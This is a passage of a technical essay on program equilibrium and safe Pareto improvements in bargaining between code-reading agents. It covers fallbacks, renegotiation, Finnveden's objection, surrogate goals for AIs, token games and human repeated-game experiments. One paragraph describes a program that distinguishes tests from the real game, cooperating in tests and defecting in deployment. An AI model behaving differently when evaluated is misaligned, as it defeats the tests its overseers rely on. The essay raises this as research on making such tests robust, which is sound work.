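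The players might try to improve on the PMM by renegotiating again, using the result of each round as the default outcome for the next. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that the players might still end up barely above the PMM, even if every round had to make both of them better off. Their Proposition 5 covers bargaining problems in which the players cannot both get their highest feasible payoffs. For any number of rounds and any margin, however small, some beliefs that satisfy the paper's assumptions leave the players within that margin of the PMM.

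Suppose the Scheduling Game has ten rounds of renegotiation, starting from (1, 1). Player 1's program raises its cap on player 2's payoff by 0.01 each round, from 1 to 1.1. Player 1 expects player 2's program to raise its cap on player 1's payoff by 0.19 each round, which would take them to (2.9, 1.1). If player 2's program never lets player 1 have more than 2.9, player 1 can't do better. But if player 2 uses the same strategy and has the same expectations about player 1, each gains only 0.01 per round, and they finish at (1.1, 1.1). Even after ten agreements, this is well below the (2, 2) they would average by tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2.

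### Players who know each other's strategies

The PMM comes from research on communication before a game. In *A Model of Pre-Game Communication*, Rabin (1994) studies two players who can talk for a long time before they act. He finds that if they play an equilibrium, each player gets at least as much as in their worst Pareto-efficient Nash equilibrium. A player who can't persuade the other can always let them choose the equilibrium, so neither has a reason to accept less.

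Rabin takes the minimum over efficient Nash equilibria, whereas DiGiovanni and colleagues take it over all efficient outcomes. Both methods give 1 in the Scheduling Game, because slots 1 and 2 are efficient equilibria and no lottery between them gives either player less than 1. The methods can differ in games where some efficient outcomes aren't equilibria.

As DiGiovanni and colleagues explain, Rabin's concept of *negotiated equilibrium* requires each player to know the other's exact strategy, including how they randomise. In bargaining problems, this guarantees both players their PMM payoffs. Rabin also considers *negotiated rationalizability*, which lets players have mistaken beliefs about each other and does not provide this guarantee. If each player believes that the other will eventually give way, both may hold out until negotiations end.

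Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, reports that Rabin could still use the weaker concept to derive bounds on players' expected payoffs when they can talk without limit. A player's expectations can satisfy such a bound even if the result doesn't. For example, a player who can get 1 by giving way will insist only if they expect to average at least 1 by doing so, but if both players expect this, they can both insist and fail to meet. Costa-Gomes (2002), in *A suggested interpretation of some experimental results on preplay communication*, adapted Rabin's model to earlier experiments on coordination and bargaining and found the data generally consistent with it.

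Players in a subjective equilibrium of a program game can be just as wrong about each other as players under negotiated rationalizability. But if both programs include their owners' projections, each player still gets a payoff of 1 when their demands clash in the Scheduling Game. Each player must believe that adding the projection will not make the other's program less generous, but doesn't need to predict the other's demand.

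## Which outcomes each belief about punishment supports

The guarantee of 1 in the Scheduling Game depends on the belief that rivals won't respond worse to a player who changes their program to accept more outcomes. Players might instead believe that rivals punish every change of program, none, or only some of the time. The table compares the outcomes each belief supports. The two middle columns assume that players are right about each other's programs. Programs that respond to each other can also draw joint lotteries.

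| What players believe | Prisoner's Dilemma | Scheduling Game | Scheduling Game if players misjudge each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change brings minmax punishment, which may be random | Every feasible pair with at least 1 each | Every feasible pair with at least 3/7 each | 3/7 each if both programs punish |
| Any change brings the harshest fixed action | Every feasible pair with at least 1 each | Every feasible pair with at least 1 each | Possibly 0 each |
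| A selfish change brings punishment with probability L | (2, 2) if L is at least 1/2 | Slot 1 or slot 2 if L is at least 2/3; a coin toss between them if L is at least 1/3 | Possibly 0 each |
| No change brings any response | (1, 1) only | Base-game equilibria, from (3, 1) and (1, 3) down to (3/7, 3/7) | Possibly 0 each |
| Harmless additions go unpunished, but other changes may not | Every feasible pair with at least 1 each | Every feasible pair with at least 1 each, if both players extend their programs | At least 1 each, if both players extend their programs |

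### If rivals punish every change

To find the harshest punishment in the Scheduling Game, suppose player 2 picks slots 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities a, b and c. Player 1 averages 3a by picking slot 1, b by picking slot 2 and c by picking slot 3. Let m be the largest of these three numbers, which is what player 1 gets by responding well. Then a is at most m/3, while b and c are at most m. The probabilities add up to 1, so

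1 = a + b + c ≤ m/3 + m + m = 7m/3,

and m can't be less than 3/7. Player 2 reaches this limit with a = 1/7 and b = c = 3/7.

Tennenholtz lets punishers randomise in this way. A punisher who had to choose a single slot in advance could not push player 1's payoff below 1.

Only random threats can sustain outcomes that are worse for both players than meeting in slot 3. One example is the earlier equilibrium in which they miss half their meetings and average 0.5 each. With a fixed punishment, a player could leave that arrangement, match the punishing slot and get at least 1.

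The feasible payoff pairs form the triangle with corners (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 3). Random threats can sustain about 91% of its area. Fixed threats can sustain exactly half, the pairs that give each player at least the PMM payoff of 1. So if players could threaten only fixed slots, every equilibrium would give each of them at least the PMM payoff without renegotiation.

This relies on the punisher choosing the slot in advance. A program that read "always slot 3" in the other player's program could pick slot 1 and leave that player with nothing. Players can protect themselves by randomising, but that secures them only 3/7.

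In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it makes no difference whether punishers can randomise, because the harshest punishment is to defect for certain.

### If nobody responds to any change

If each player is certain that the rival will take the same action whatever program it reads, each chooses the best reply to that action. If both have predicted correctly, their actions are best replies to each other and so form a Nash equilibrium of the base game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

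Duclaux and colleagues prove a similar result about what programs can observe. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any action, they can always switch to a program that takes it but looks the same to the rival. Suppose player 1's action in some equilibrium isn't a best reply to player 2's action. Player 1 could then gain by submitting a program that looks the same but takes the best reply, because player 2's program would receive the same information and act as before. The original programs could therefore not have been an equilibrium. So when both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria in which nobody randomises produce exactly the same outcomes as those of the base game.

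This can happen even if programs have a good deal of information about each other. For example, suppose player 2's program receives only the results of a set of tests of player 1's program. If player 1's program can distinguish the tests from the real game, it can cooperate in every test and defect in the real game. As Duclaux and colleagues point out, tests can deter this only if they look the same as the real game.

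Players in the Scheduling Game lose less when nobody responds, because matching on any slot is already a base-game equilibrium. But they can still get stuck in a bad equilibrium. If each picks their own favourite slot with probability 3/4 and the other's favourite with probability 1/4, neither can gain by changing, and both average 0.75. The two minmax mixtures also form an equilibrium, in which each player averages only 3/7. Ruling out all punishment therefore makes cooperation impossible in the Prisoner's Dilemma but still allows the worst equilibrium payoffs in the Scheduling Game.

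### If rivals tolerate only harmless changes

DiGiovanni and colleagues make a much narrower no-punishment assumption. Their Assumption 4 rules out punishment only for unsuccessful offers to renegotiate, so rivals can still punish a player for changing the underlying program.

Tennenholtz's program satisfies the assumption if we modify it to ignore any added offer and compare only the default programs. It still punishes every other change and supports the same payoffs as the original, including mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Believing that offers go unpunished is therefore compatible with believing that defection is severely punished.

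Players can also cooperate through renegotiation. Suppose both submit "always defect" as their default program and offer to replace mutual defection with mutual cooperation. They get 2 each. A player who withdraws the offer gets 1, because the other program goes back to defecting. This counts as punishment for withdrawing an offer under the comparative definition. Assumption 4 allows it, because the assumption only prevents rivals from punishing a player for adding an offer.

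The PMP-extension can weaken threats. In the Scheduling Game, suppose player 2's default program would punish player 1 with an average payoff of 3/7. If both players have extended their programs and treat the average payoffs from the punishment as the default outcome, they will renegotiate, and player 1 will get 1 instead. A threat to push player 1 below the PMM therefore no longer works. But player 2's projection gives player 1 no more than 1, so player 1 still can't gain by abandoning an agreement that pays at least 1.

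In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the extension doesn't weaken the threat of punishment. The PMM is (0, 0), because the outcome where one player cooperates alone is efficient and gives that player 0. Punishing a defector leads to (1, 1), which is above the PMM. Every outcome in player 2's projection of (1, 1) gives player 1 exactly 1, so a defector can't use renegotiation to escape punishment.

### If rivals punish some of the time

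Players don't have to be certain of punishment to cooperate. Let T be the payoff for defecting alone, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. Suppose a player thinks that the rival will cooperate with a cooperator, but will respond to a defector by defecting with probability L. Defecting then averages (1 − L)T + LP, so cooperating is at least as good if

R ≥ (1 − L)T + LP, or L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

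In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, this is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

Rivals who always defect don't affect this calculation if the player submits a program that defects against them, as FairBot does. L is therefore the chance that a rival who would cooperate with a cooperator would also punish a defector. A player who thinks that half of possible rivals always defect can still have good reason to cooperate with the others.

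The discount factor δ and the chance of simulating, 1 − ε, have the same threshold. A defector's average payoff is

- (1 − δ)T + δP against grim trigger in a repeated game;
- εT + (1 − ε)P against Oesterheld's simulating program; and
- (1 − L)T + LP against a rival who punishes with probability L.

In each case, the defector gets a weighted average of T and the punishment payoff P, and cooperation requires the weight on P to be at least (T − R)/(T − P). In a repeated game, this weight is the later rounds' share of the whole game's value. For the simulating program, it is the chance that the program checks its opponent before acting, and for an uncertain player, it is the chance that the rival punishes. The payoff for cooperating with a defector doesn't matter because no player in these comparisons does that.

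The match between δ and ε extends beyond this formula. Cooper and colleagues prove that when all the other players use the correlated simulating programs, a player's expected payoff in the program game is ε times the expected total payoff in the corresponding repeated game, which ends after each round with probability ε. With ε = 1%, the repeated game lasts 100 rounds on average. Players who always cooperate earn an average total of 200, and 1% of that is 2, their payoff in a single play of the program game. Kovarik and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for shared simulations.

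If several things could prevent punishment, the weights multiply, so punishment can fail to deter defection even when each weight alone would be high enough. Suppose player 1 is 70% sure that player 2 submitted Oesterheld's program with ε = 30%, and otherwise expects unconditional cooperation. Each weight is 0.7, well above 1/2, but the chance that player 2's program checks player 1's is only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Always defecting then averages 3 − 2 × 0.49 = 2.02, slightly more than cooperating.

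The threshold on ε ensures that a player can't gain by always defecting, but a player can still gain by defecting occasionally when programs use private random numbers, as the earlier example with T = 5 showed.

The same formula applies to greedy demands in the Scheduling Game. Suppose the players have agreed to meet in slot 1, which gives player 2 a payoff of 1, and player 2 considers insisting on slot 2. If player 1 gives way, player 2 gets 3, and if player 1 holds firm, player 2 gets 0. Player 2 keeps to the agreement if the chance of player 1 holding firm is at least

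(3 − 1)/(3 − 0) = 2/3.

If they had instead agreed to toss a coin between slots 1 and 2, player 2's expected payoff would be 2, and the threshold would be only 1/3. Weaker threats can sustain an even bargain because neither player would gain as much by breaking it.

Ordinary game theory in effect sets L to zero, since it assumes that a player's change of strategy won't affect what the others do. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, call players under this assumption *opaque*. They study *translucent* players, who may believe that others would respond to a change of strategy. Suppose that all the players are rational, that each believes the others would stay rational even if she switched strategy, that each believes the others would also still hold this belief if she switched, and so on. Halpern and Pass show that this rules out only *minimax dominated* strategies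 and any that become minimax dominated once those are removed. A strategy is minimax dominated if another strategy's worst outcome is better than its best.

Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma passes this test because defecting guarantees only 1, while cooperating might earn 2. All three slots in the Scheduling Game pass too, because each could earn at least 1, while even the best mixture guarantees only 3/7. So players can be rational, and confident of each other's rationality, and still miss the meeting. To predict more, we have to specify how likely they think each response is.

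### Which equilibrium players reach

A belief about punishment can support an outcome without making it likely. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium no matter how much of each other's code the programs can read, so players may not use effective punishment even when it is available.

Duclaux and colleagues study which equilibrium emerges when successful programs become more common. They use eight programs and slightly different payoffs, with T = 3, R = 2, P = 0, and −1 for cooperating with a defector. The programs' equilibria include full cooperation, full defection, and a mixture in which both players cooperate 11/18 of the time. In the simulations, programs meet at random, and a program's share of the population grows if the program earns more than average. Every simulated population began with a random mix of the eight programs and ended up fully cooperative.

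The surviving populations still contained programs that punish. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players use a length-limited version of FairBot with probability at least 1/9. Other programs can help punish defectors, but unconditional cooperators can't make up more than two-thirds of the population. If they did, a program that always defected would average more than 2 (3 × 2/3) and spread. At least a third of the population must therefore punish defection. This third is the threshold for L with these payoffs, (3 − 2)/(3 − 0) = 1/3.

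Duclaux and colleagues give each program only partial information about its opponent. A program cooperates if it assigns a high enough probability to its opponent being one it is meant to cooperate with. When the required probability is 80% and the information reflects how the programs behave, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium once programs can resolve 48% of their uncertainty about the opponent. Every simulated population reaches full cooperation at that level, but at 47% every equilibrium is full defection. The threshold falls to 14% when the required probability is 50%, while programs that require certainty need complete information.

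These results suggest that players who can read enough of each other's code may settle on cooperation without agreeing to it beforehand. But the results come from a small, hand-picked set of programs. Full cooperation was reached by 97.5% of populations with a different set of ten programs, and by 95.9% with the original eight under the opposite assumption about an unsolved problem on the length of proofs.

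The simulations also cover only the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the programs never have to choose between one player's favourite bargain and the other's. In the Scheduling Game, none of the beliefs in the table favours slot 1 over slot 2. Harsher threats make the choice harder by adding possible agreements.

### When players are wrong about each other

If players believe that nobody responds to a change of program, each defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma whatever they expect the other to do, so each gets at least 1 even if they predict wrongly. In the Scheduling Game, players with the same belief can both get nothing if each wrongly expects the other to give way.

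Misjudging L can hurt or help the players. If both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma believe L is 40% when it is actually 100%, they defect and get 1 each, although they could have cooperated and gotten 2 each. If both believe L is 60% when neither would punish, they cooperate and get 2 each. The two players therefore do better together when they overestimate L than when they underestimate it, although a player who was the only one to learn that L was overestimated could have gained by defecting.

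The PMM guarantee of DiGiovanni and colleagues holds even if players are badly wrong about each other's demands, but the payoff it guarantees depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that payoff is only 0, less than the 1 a player can secure by always defecting. The guarantee therefore protects players who would otherwise fail to coordinate, but does not stop them from defecting.

If both players believe that the extension is safe and both submit extended programs, each gets at least 1 in the Scheduling Game, because the sets of outcomes that their programs accept overlap. This holds even if the players are wrong about whether rivals punish the extension. A player who extends a program alone isn't guaranteed this payoff against a rival who punishes the extension.

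## Whether a rival could gain by punishing a change of program

When both players extend their programs in the Scheduling Game, they get (1, 1) instead of (0, 0) if their demands clash, so each player in effect offers the other a fallback. The offer is safe only if the rival won't bargain harder because of it, and DiGiovanni and colleagues assume in their theorem that players are certain the rival won't.

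### The original defence and Finnveden's objection

DiGiovanni and colleagues originally argued that the fallback gives player 2 no new way to gain at player 1's expense, as long as player 2's program keeps accepting the same outcomes as before. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* concludes that a rival who responded to the fallback by accepting less would also hurt themselves, so only someone who punished pointlessly would do it.

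Lukas Finnveden, who commented on the paper, found a gap in this argument. Player 2 also chooses which outcomes to accept, and the fallback affects that choice. A greedy demand risks a clash, and the fallback makes that clash less harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that the extended program offers its fallback to any rival who uses a CSR program, however greedy, so the rival risks little by demanding more.

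This can hurt player 1, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose player 2 expects to meet one of many programs, all of which offer the fallback and accept a coin toss between slots 1 and 2. A share q of them would also accept slot 2, which gives (1, 3). Player 2 sets one policy towards all of them, either accepting the coin toss or insisting on slot 2 and taking the fallback if that fails.

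The coin toss gives player 2 an average of 2. If there were no fallback, insisting would average 3q, which is more than 2 when q is above 2/3. With the fallback, insisting averages

3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q,

which is more than 2 when q is above 1/2.

At q = 0.6, player 2 averages 1.8 by insisting on slot 2 without the fallback and 2.2 with it. The fallback therefore leads player 2 to give up the coin toss and insist. Player 1 then gets 1, whether their program gives way or falls back, but would have got 2 without offering the fallback. The players' average total falls from 4 to 3.2.

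The fallback doesn't always hurt player 1. The table shows what happens if player 1's own program refuses slot 2.

| Share q that would accept slot 2 | Without the fallback | With the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Player 2 accepts the coin toss; player 1 gets 2 | Player 2 accepts the coin toss; player 1 gets 2 |
| Between 1/2 and 2/3 | Player 2 accepts the coin toss; player 1 gets 2 | Player 2 insists; player 1 gets 1 |
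| Above 2/3 | Player 2 insists; player 1 gets 0 | Player 2 insists; player 1 gets 1 |

If player 1 thinks every value of q is equally likely, the fallback loses a unit with probability 1/6 and gains one with probability 1/3, so player 1 should offer it despite the objection. But the objection does show that a player can reasonably doubt that fallbacks will go unpunished, while the theorem requires certainty that they will.

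### Why a rival might treat every program alike

Player 2's program can read player 1's, so it seems odd for player 2 to use the same policy against every program player 1 might use. If player 2 insisted only against programs that would give way and accepted the coin toss from the rest, player 2 would average 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 2.6.

But some programs may give way only to a rival who never makes exceptions. Before accepting slot 2, such a program could check whether player 2's program would settle for the coin toss after a refusal. If so, it would refuse slot 2. When all the programs that might give way run this check, a player 2 who makes exceptions gets only 2 against every program. Insisting against every program averages 2.2, so player 2 does better by making no exceptions.

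This completes the counterexample to the original defence. Player 2 insists because insisting has the higher expected payoff given player 2's beliefs, not out of spite or carelessness.

The 2024 version of *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* described the assumptions as "mild". A revision, *Update for readers*, last updated on 4 July 2026, calls them "arguably strong" and says that Finnveden's point makes the original defence "pretty questionable". However, it still calls the belief natural because a rival who punished the extension would also be worse off.

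### A fallback that depends on the rival's response

The proposed repair is to offer the fallback only to rivals who don't bargain harder because of it. Player 1's program would work out which outcomes player 2's program accepts with the fallback and which it accepts without it. If player 2's program accepts the coin toss only when there is no fallback, player 1's program would withdraw the fallback.

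In the example with q = 0.6, player 2 could no longer insist on slot 2 against players who offer a fallback and still collect the fallback from those who refuse. Insisting would average 1.8, so player 2 would accept the coin toss. This works for any q, because a player 2 who singles out players with fallbacks averages 3q against them, the same as insisting earns against players without one, and so has no reason to treat the two groups differently.

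No one has yet proved that the repair works. *Update for readers* calls it promising, but its author is "not very confident" that it works. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks making the offer conditional looks straightforward, but still wants to confirm that the idea makes sense formally.

A proof would have to show that no rival can gain by responding worse to the conditional fallback than to a program without it, and that two players who both use conditional fallbacks still reach the PMM. The second claim isn't obvious, because each program now tests the other. Each might wait for the result of the other's test, or each might misclassify the other's condition as harder bargaining and withdraw its fallback. A pair of conditional programs that ended up with (0, 0) would be a counterexample to the guarantee.

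### Rivals who judge by coarse features

Player 1's program can deter player 2 from bargaining harder by withdrawing the fallback, but only if player 2 wants the fallback. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore treats rivals who decline to take part in any improvement as a separate problem. It credits James Faville and Finnveden with the worry that such rivals might base their demands on something as coarse as whether the other player uses safe Pareto improvements at all.

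Programmers sometimes rely on coarse features. Filan recalls a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament for readable programs in which many entrants wrote programs that cooperated with any program containing a particular string of text and defected against the rest. He thought the rule didn't quite make sense on reflection, but that a simple text check can be better than nothing when a program can't do much computation on the other's code.

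A rival using a coarse rule may bargain harder against players who offer a fallback, even if the rival has no use for one. Suppose player 2 can't fully analyse the other program and believes that 70% of players who offer a fallback will give in to a demand for slot 2, compared with 50% of other players. Perhaps the players most afraid of a clash are also the most likely to offer a fallback. Insisting on slot 2 then averages 2.1 against players who offer a fallback and 1.5 against others, while the coin toss averages 2 against both. So player 2 insists only against players who offer a fallback. Making the fallback conditional doesn't help player 1 here, because player 2 was never going to use it.

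Coarse rules can also undermine the repair when the rival does want the fallback. Return to q = 0.6, and suppose player 2 can see that a program offers a fallback but not whether the offer is conditional. If a share c of the offers are conditional, player 2 averages

1.8 + 0.4(1 − c)

by insisting against everyone with a fallback. This is more than 2 if c is below 1/2. A player whose conditional program refuses slot 2 then withdraws the fallback and gets 0. An unconditional fallback would have given that player 1, and no fallback at all would have given 2. The conditional version protects its users only once enough players have adopted it.

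These examples rely on what player 2 happens to believe. More convincing evidence against the assumption would be an equilibrium in which the players predict each other correctly and still bargain harder against anyone who offers a fallback. To defend the assumption, someone would have to prove that no such equilibrium exists, or show that any such equilibrium requires code-reading limits that capable players wouldn't face.

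### When one player commits first

So far the players have submitted their programs at the same time. Suppose instead that player 1 commits first and player 2 reads the program before choosing a reply. Player 1 demands a lottery that picks slot 1 three-quarters of the time and slot 2 otherwise, which gives expected payoffs of (2.5, 1.5). By refusing, player 2 would lose 1.5 without a fallback and 0.5 with a fallback of (1, 1), so player 2 does better to accept in both cases.

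The fallback matters more if player 1 demands slot 1. Player 2 then gets 1 by either accepting or falling back, so player 1 can no longer be sure that player 2 will accept. Player 1 can give player 2 a reason to accept by demanding slightly less, such as (2.99, 1.01). A fallback at the PMM is never better for player 2 than giving in completely, so a well-informed player 2 never strictly prefers it to an efficient agreement.

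By offering a fallback, the first player could also reveal private information to whoever moves second, a possibility that DiGiovanni and colleagues list among their open questions. For example, a country that offers to replace war with something milder might reveal that it expects to lose the war, and its rival might demand more as a result.

The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument doesn't depend on simultaneous commitment, but says it still needs to check this more precisely. Two complications are that a player who moves first may announce a commitment to influence the other player's, and that advanced AIs might respond to the beliefs and decision theory behind a commitment as well as to the commitment itself. If players who have already seen a rival's commitment are harder to persuade, a player who waits too long may also lose the chance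 to agree on an improvement.

Proving a version of the theorem for players who move in a stated order would settle the basic question. A counterexample would be a game in which the first player does better without a fallback, by more than the tiny concession needed to break a tie. Such a game seems most likely to involve private information.

### Demands that depend on who takes part

The unpublished work on sequential play relies on a condition called *participation independence*. A player satisfies it if they make the same demands they would have made had the rival refused to take part in the improvement. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* reports that, under stronger assumptions about beliefs, players who move in sequence want to meet this condition and to renegotiate with others who meet it.

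The Center on Long-Term Risk also defines *foreknowledge independence*. A player satisfies it if knowing in advance that the rival wouldn't take part would not have changed the player's demands. In its example, a player demands 60% of a pie whether or not the rival takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if they had known in advance that the rival wouldn't. This player satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence.

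The two nations dividing a territory worth 100 show why a player might behave this way. War gives each nation −50, and the fallback replaces war with 0. Suppose one nation believes that its rival will certainly accept an even split and will concede 60 with probability 90%. Without a fallback, demanding 60 averages

0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × (−50) = 49,

which is less than 50. With the fallback, it averages 54. A nation that expects its rival to accept the fallback therefore demands 60, and its program may make that demand of everyone. If the rival turns out not to accept fallbacks, the nations have a 10% chance of war. Had the first nation known this beforehand, it would have demanded 50 and there would have been no war.

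Under participation independence, a player makes the same demands whether or not the rival takes part, so the rival doesn't weaken their own bargaining position by taking part. DiGiovanni and colleagues' renegotiation programs satisfy this condition automatically because the players choose them independently and the programs' default demands never vary.

The Center on Long-Term Risk is less sure how to argue for foreknowledge independence, though some researchers consider it important. One advantage is that developers can give an AI a fallback knowing that this won't make conflict more likely with AIs that don't use fallbacks.

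The conditional fallback checks for something close to participation independence, so it leaves the other problem unsolved. Return to q = 0.6 in the Scheduling Game, and suppose player 2 insists on slot 2 against everyone, with or without a fallback. Player 2 isn't singling anyone out and so keeps the right to conditional fallbacks. If a share r of all players offer one, player 2 averages

1.8 + 0.4r,

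which is more than the 2 from accepting the coin toss if r is above 1/2. Once most players offer conditional fallbacks, everyone has a reason to demand more from everyone.

This gives no individual player a reason to withdraw their fallback, because player 2 would insist against them anyway. The players may still be worse off as a group than if nobody had offered fallbacks. So a proof that participation independence is enough for each player to take part would not show that the players benefit overall.

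Whether players need foreknowledge independence depends on whether they can influence each other's demands by threatening not to take part. If the demands are fixed, a rival who refuses to take part loses the fallback and gains nothing. Refusing can help the rival only if players expect it when they set their demands. A model in which players learn something about each other's willingness to take part before choosing their demands could show whether rivals would refuse to take part without foreknowledge independence. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes its current versions of both definitions as provisional and plans to make them precise enough to compare.

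### Proving what would have happened otherwise

Player 1's program can check how player 2's program would respond to a different input by running it on that input. This check is enough for the conditional fallback, at least in an idealised program game. But it can't show whether player 2 would have written a different program without the prospect of a fallback, because that depends on player 2's reasoning before submitting the program, which the code may not record. Player 1 can therefore verify from the code that the program makes the same demand on both inputs, but not that player 2 satisfies foreknowledge independence.

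The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes that *surrogate goals* might make such checks unnecessary. A player gives their AI an additional goal so that rivals will threaten that goal instead of something the player values. For example, a player might make their AI care about protecting a worthless statue. A rival who threatens the statue should get the same concessions as one who makes an equally credible threat against the player. If the rival carries out the threat, the player loses only the statue.

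The rival would then need to verify that the AI has the new goal and controls the negotiation, but wouldn't have to work out what the AI would have demanded without that goal. It matters, though, whether the AI gets the goal before its demands are set. If it already cares about the statue, it has a reason not to provoke threats against it. If the owner sets the demands first, knowing that only the statue is at risk, the owner has less reason to limit them. Caspar Oesterheld raises a longer-term version of this problem, in which someone makes many decisions differently over 20 years because they know their AI will eventually use surrogate goals.

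*Update for readers* predicts that a proof like the one for renegotiation programs, but with different assumptions, would show that a player can benefit from unilaterally adopting a surrogate goal. Such a proof would be most useful if its assumptions didn't require anyone to verify what the player would otherwise have done.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

The promises that Sauerberg and Oesterheld study need much less transparency, and courts or concern for reputation can enforce them. The players can make their own decisions without anyone having to inspect how they reached them.

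The main example is a dispute between two countries over a sea route that melting ice has opened. Each country either announces its claim to the disputed part or occupies it with its navy. Either country could also claim the whole route, including the other's territory, but neither would do so by default, because a country always does better by claiming only the disputed part.

The countries agree to settle the matter through a *token game*. Each secretly writes "announce" or "occupy" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their choices together. They have agreed in advance on a lottery over real actions for each pair of choices, and they now carry out the one that matches their pair. Some of these lotteries include claims to the whole route, which give a higher total payoff when the countries coordinate them.

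| Choices | Payoffs in the original dispute | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only country 1 occupies | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Only country 2 occupies | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both occupy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, and neither country does worse in any row. The paper prints −5.5 for both countries occupying, but its formula gives −4, which the countries can produce with an even lottery between the original outcomes of both announcing and both occupying. The improvement is safe if the countries make the same choices in both games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players do this when two games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs.

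This rescaling avoids Finnveden's problem. Suppose a country thinks that the other will occupy with probability p. In the original dispute, occupying is better if

5(1 − p) − 10p > 2(1 − p), or p < 3/13.

The threshold is the same in the token game, because the gain from occupying successfully and the loss from a clash shrink in the same proportion. If the countries had changed only the payoff from a clash, raising it from −10 to −4, occupying would have been better for any p below 3/7. Each country would have been willing to take almost twice the risk of a clash.

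Token games can't improve the Scheduling Game. Slots 1 and 2 are already efficient, so a safe improvement must leave their payoffs unchanged, including player 1's payoffs of 3 and 1. The only rescaling that keeps both of these fixed leaves every payoff the same, so a missed meeting still gives 0. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that this kind of token game fails in any two-player game whose default outcomes include two or more different efficient payoff pairs. Bargaining problems often have this feature.

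Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider *disarmament*, in which players promise not to take certain actions. This doesn't help in the Scheduling Game either, since ruling out a slot changes the game without making every possible outcome better. Even when disarmament can help, a suitable promise may be hard to find. They prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games, though there is a fast method for token games with lotteries.

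Players can do more if they can prove what they would have done by default. They then promise to replace each inefficient default outcome with a better one, and observers check that they keep the promise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that a safe improvement of this kind exists whenever an inefficient outcome remains possible after the players rule out any action that is always worse than another. In the Scheduling Game, the players could reveal the slots they would have picked and meet in slot 3 if the picks differ.

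Sauerberg and Oesterheld acknowledge that requiring a player to prove their default is demanding, though a player could do it by announcing a plan to follow someone else's recommendation before it is published. Players who choose their own slots can't offer such proof. Once they know that a mismatch will lead to slot 3, each can claim that they would have insisted on their favourite.

Experimenters could test whether people make the same choices in a game and its rescaled token version. If people consistently chose to occupy more often in the token game, the improvement would no longer be safe.

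## Evidence from human experiments, pricing algorithms and language models

Experimenters know a good deal about how people behave when a partner can punish them later, but much less about how players respond when a rival's program changes, because few experiments let players read each other's code.

### People in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas

Experimenters can't make people play forever, so after each round they continue the game with a known probability δ, which plays the same role as the discount factor. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers that used this method or had people play a single round. The data cover 2,415 subjects, 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, and 157,170 choices.

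The first such experiment, by Roth and Murnighan in 1978, found only a modest effect of δ. Its subjects played one repeated game per treatment against a pre-programmed opponent, whereas subjects in the later experiments played many repeated games with changing human partners. Dal Bó and Fréchette used the later data to estimate what Roth and Murnighan would have found with more experienced subjects. The table gives the percentage of subjects who cooperate in the first round of a game.

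| | δ = 10.5% | δ = 50% | δ = 89.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Murnighan's subjects | 19 | 30 | 36 |
| Later experiments, first game (estimate) | 49 | 55 | 62 |
| Later experiments, seventh game (estimate) | 30 | 49 | 69 |
| Later experiments, fifteenth game (estimate) | 20 | 50 | 81 |

Grim trigger can sustain cooperation with these payoffs only if δ is at least 1/3. Beginners cooperate almost as often below this threshold as above it, but by the fifteenth game the gap in cooperation rates between the lowest and highest δ has grown from about 14 percentage points to 61.

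Subjects seem to learn what to expect from each other. A subject whose last partner opened with cooperation is 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next partner, who is usually a different person. A subject whose last game ran for 15 rounds is also 6 percentage points more likely to cooperate than one whose last game ran for 5.

A threat that could sustain cooperation often doesn't. In the seventh game, subjects cooperate 49% of the time when cooperation can be an equilibrium and 14% of the time when it can't. Doubt about the partner explains part of the shortfall. Suppose a player must choose between grim trigger and constant defection, and thinks the partner has made the same choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, grim trigger is the better choice if the probability that the partner also chose it is at least

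(1 − δ)/δ.

The required probability is 1/3 when δ is 75% and 1/9 when δ is 90%. When it is above 1/2, Dal Bó and Fréchette find that people cooperate about as rarely as in a single round, even if cooperation is an equilibrium. People cooperate at high rates only when the required probability is small. In two treatments with δ = 87.5%, for example, subjects cooperate 86% of the time when the required probability is about 5%, but only about a third of the time when it is about 35%.

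### Which punishments people use

A subject whose partner always cooperates never reveals how they would have responded to a defection. Researchers therefore estimate which mix of strategies best fits subjects' choices across many games, allowing for occasional mistakes. Dal Bó and Fréchette have also asked subjects to submit their strategies in advance, and found that the two methods give broadly similar results.

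Three strategies explain most of the behavior: constant defection, grim trigger and tit for tat. Together they account for more than half of the subjects in 15 of 17 treatments. One treatment, run by Dreber and colleagues with 22 subjects, had payoffs equivalent to those used here and δ = 75%. The estimates were:

| Strategy | Share of subjects |
|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 40% |
| Always defect | 30% |
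| Grim trigger | 21% |
| Defect first, then copy the partner | 9% |
| Always cooperate | 0% |

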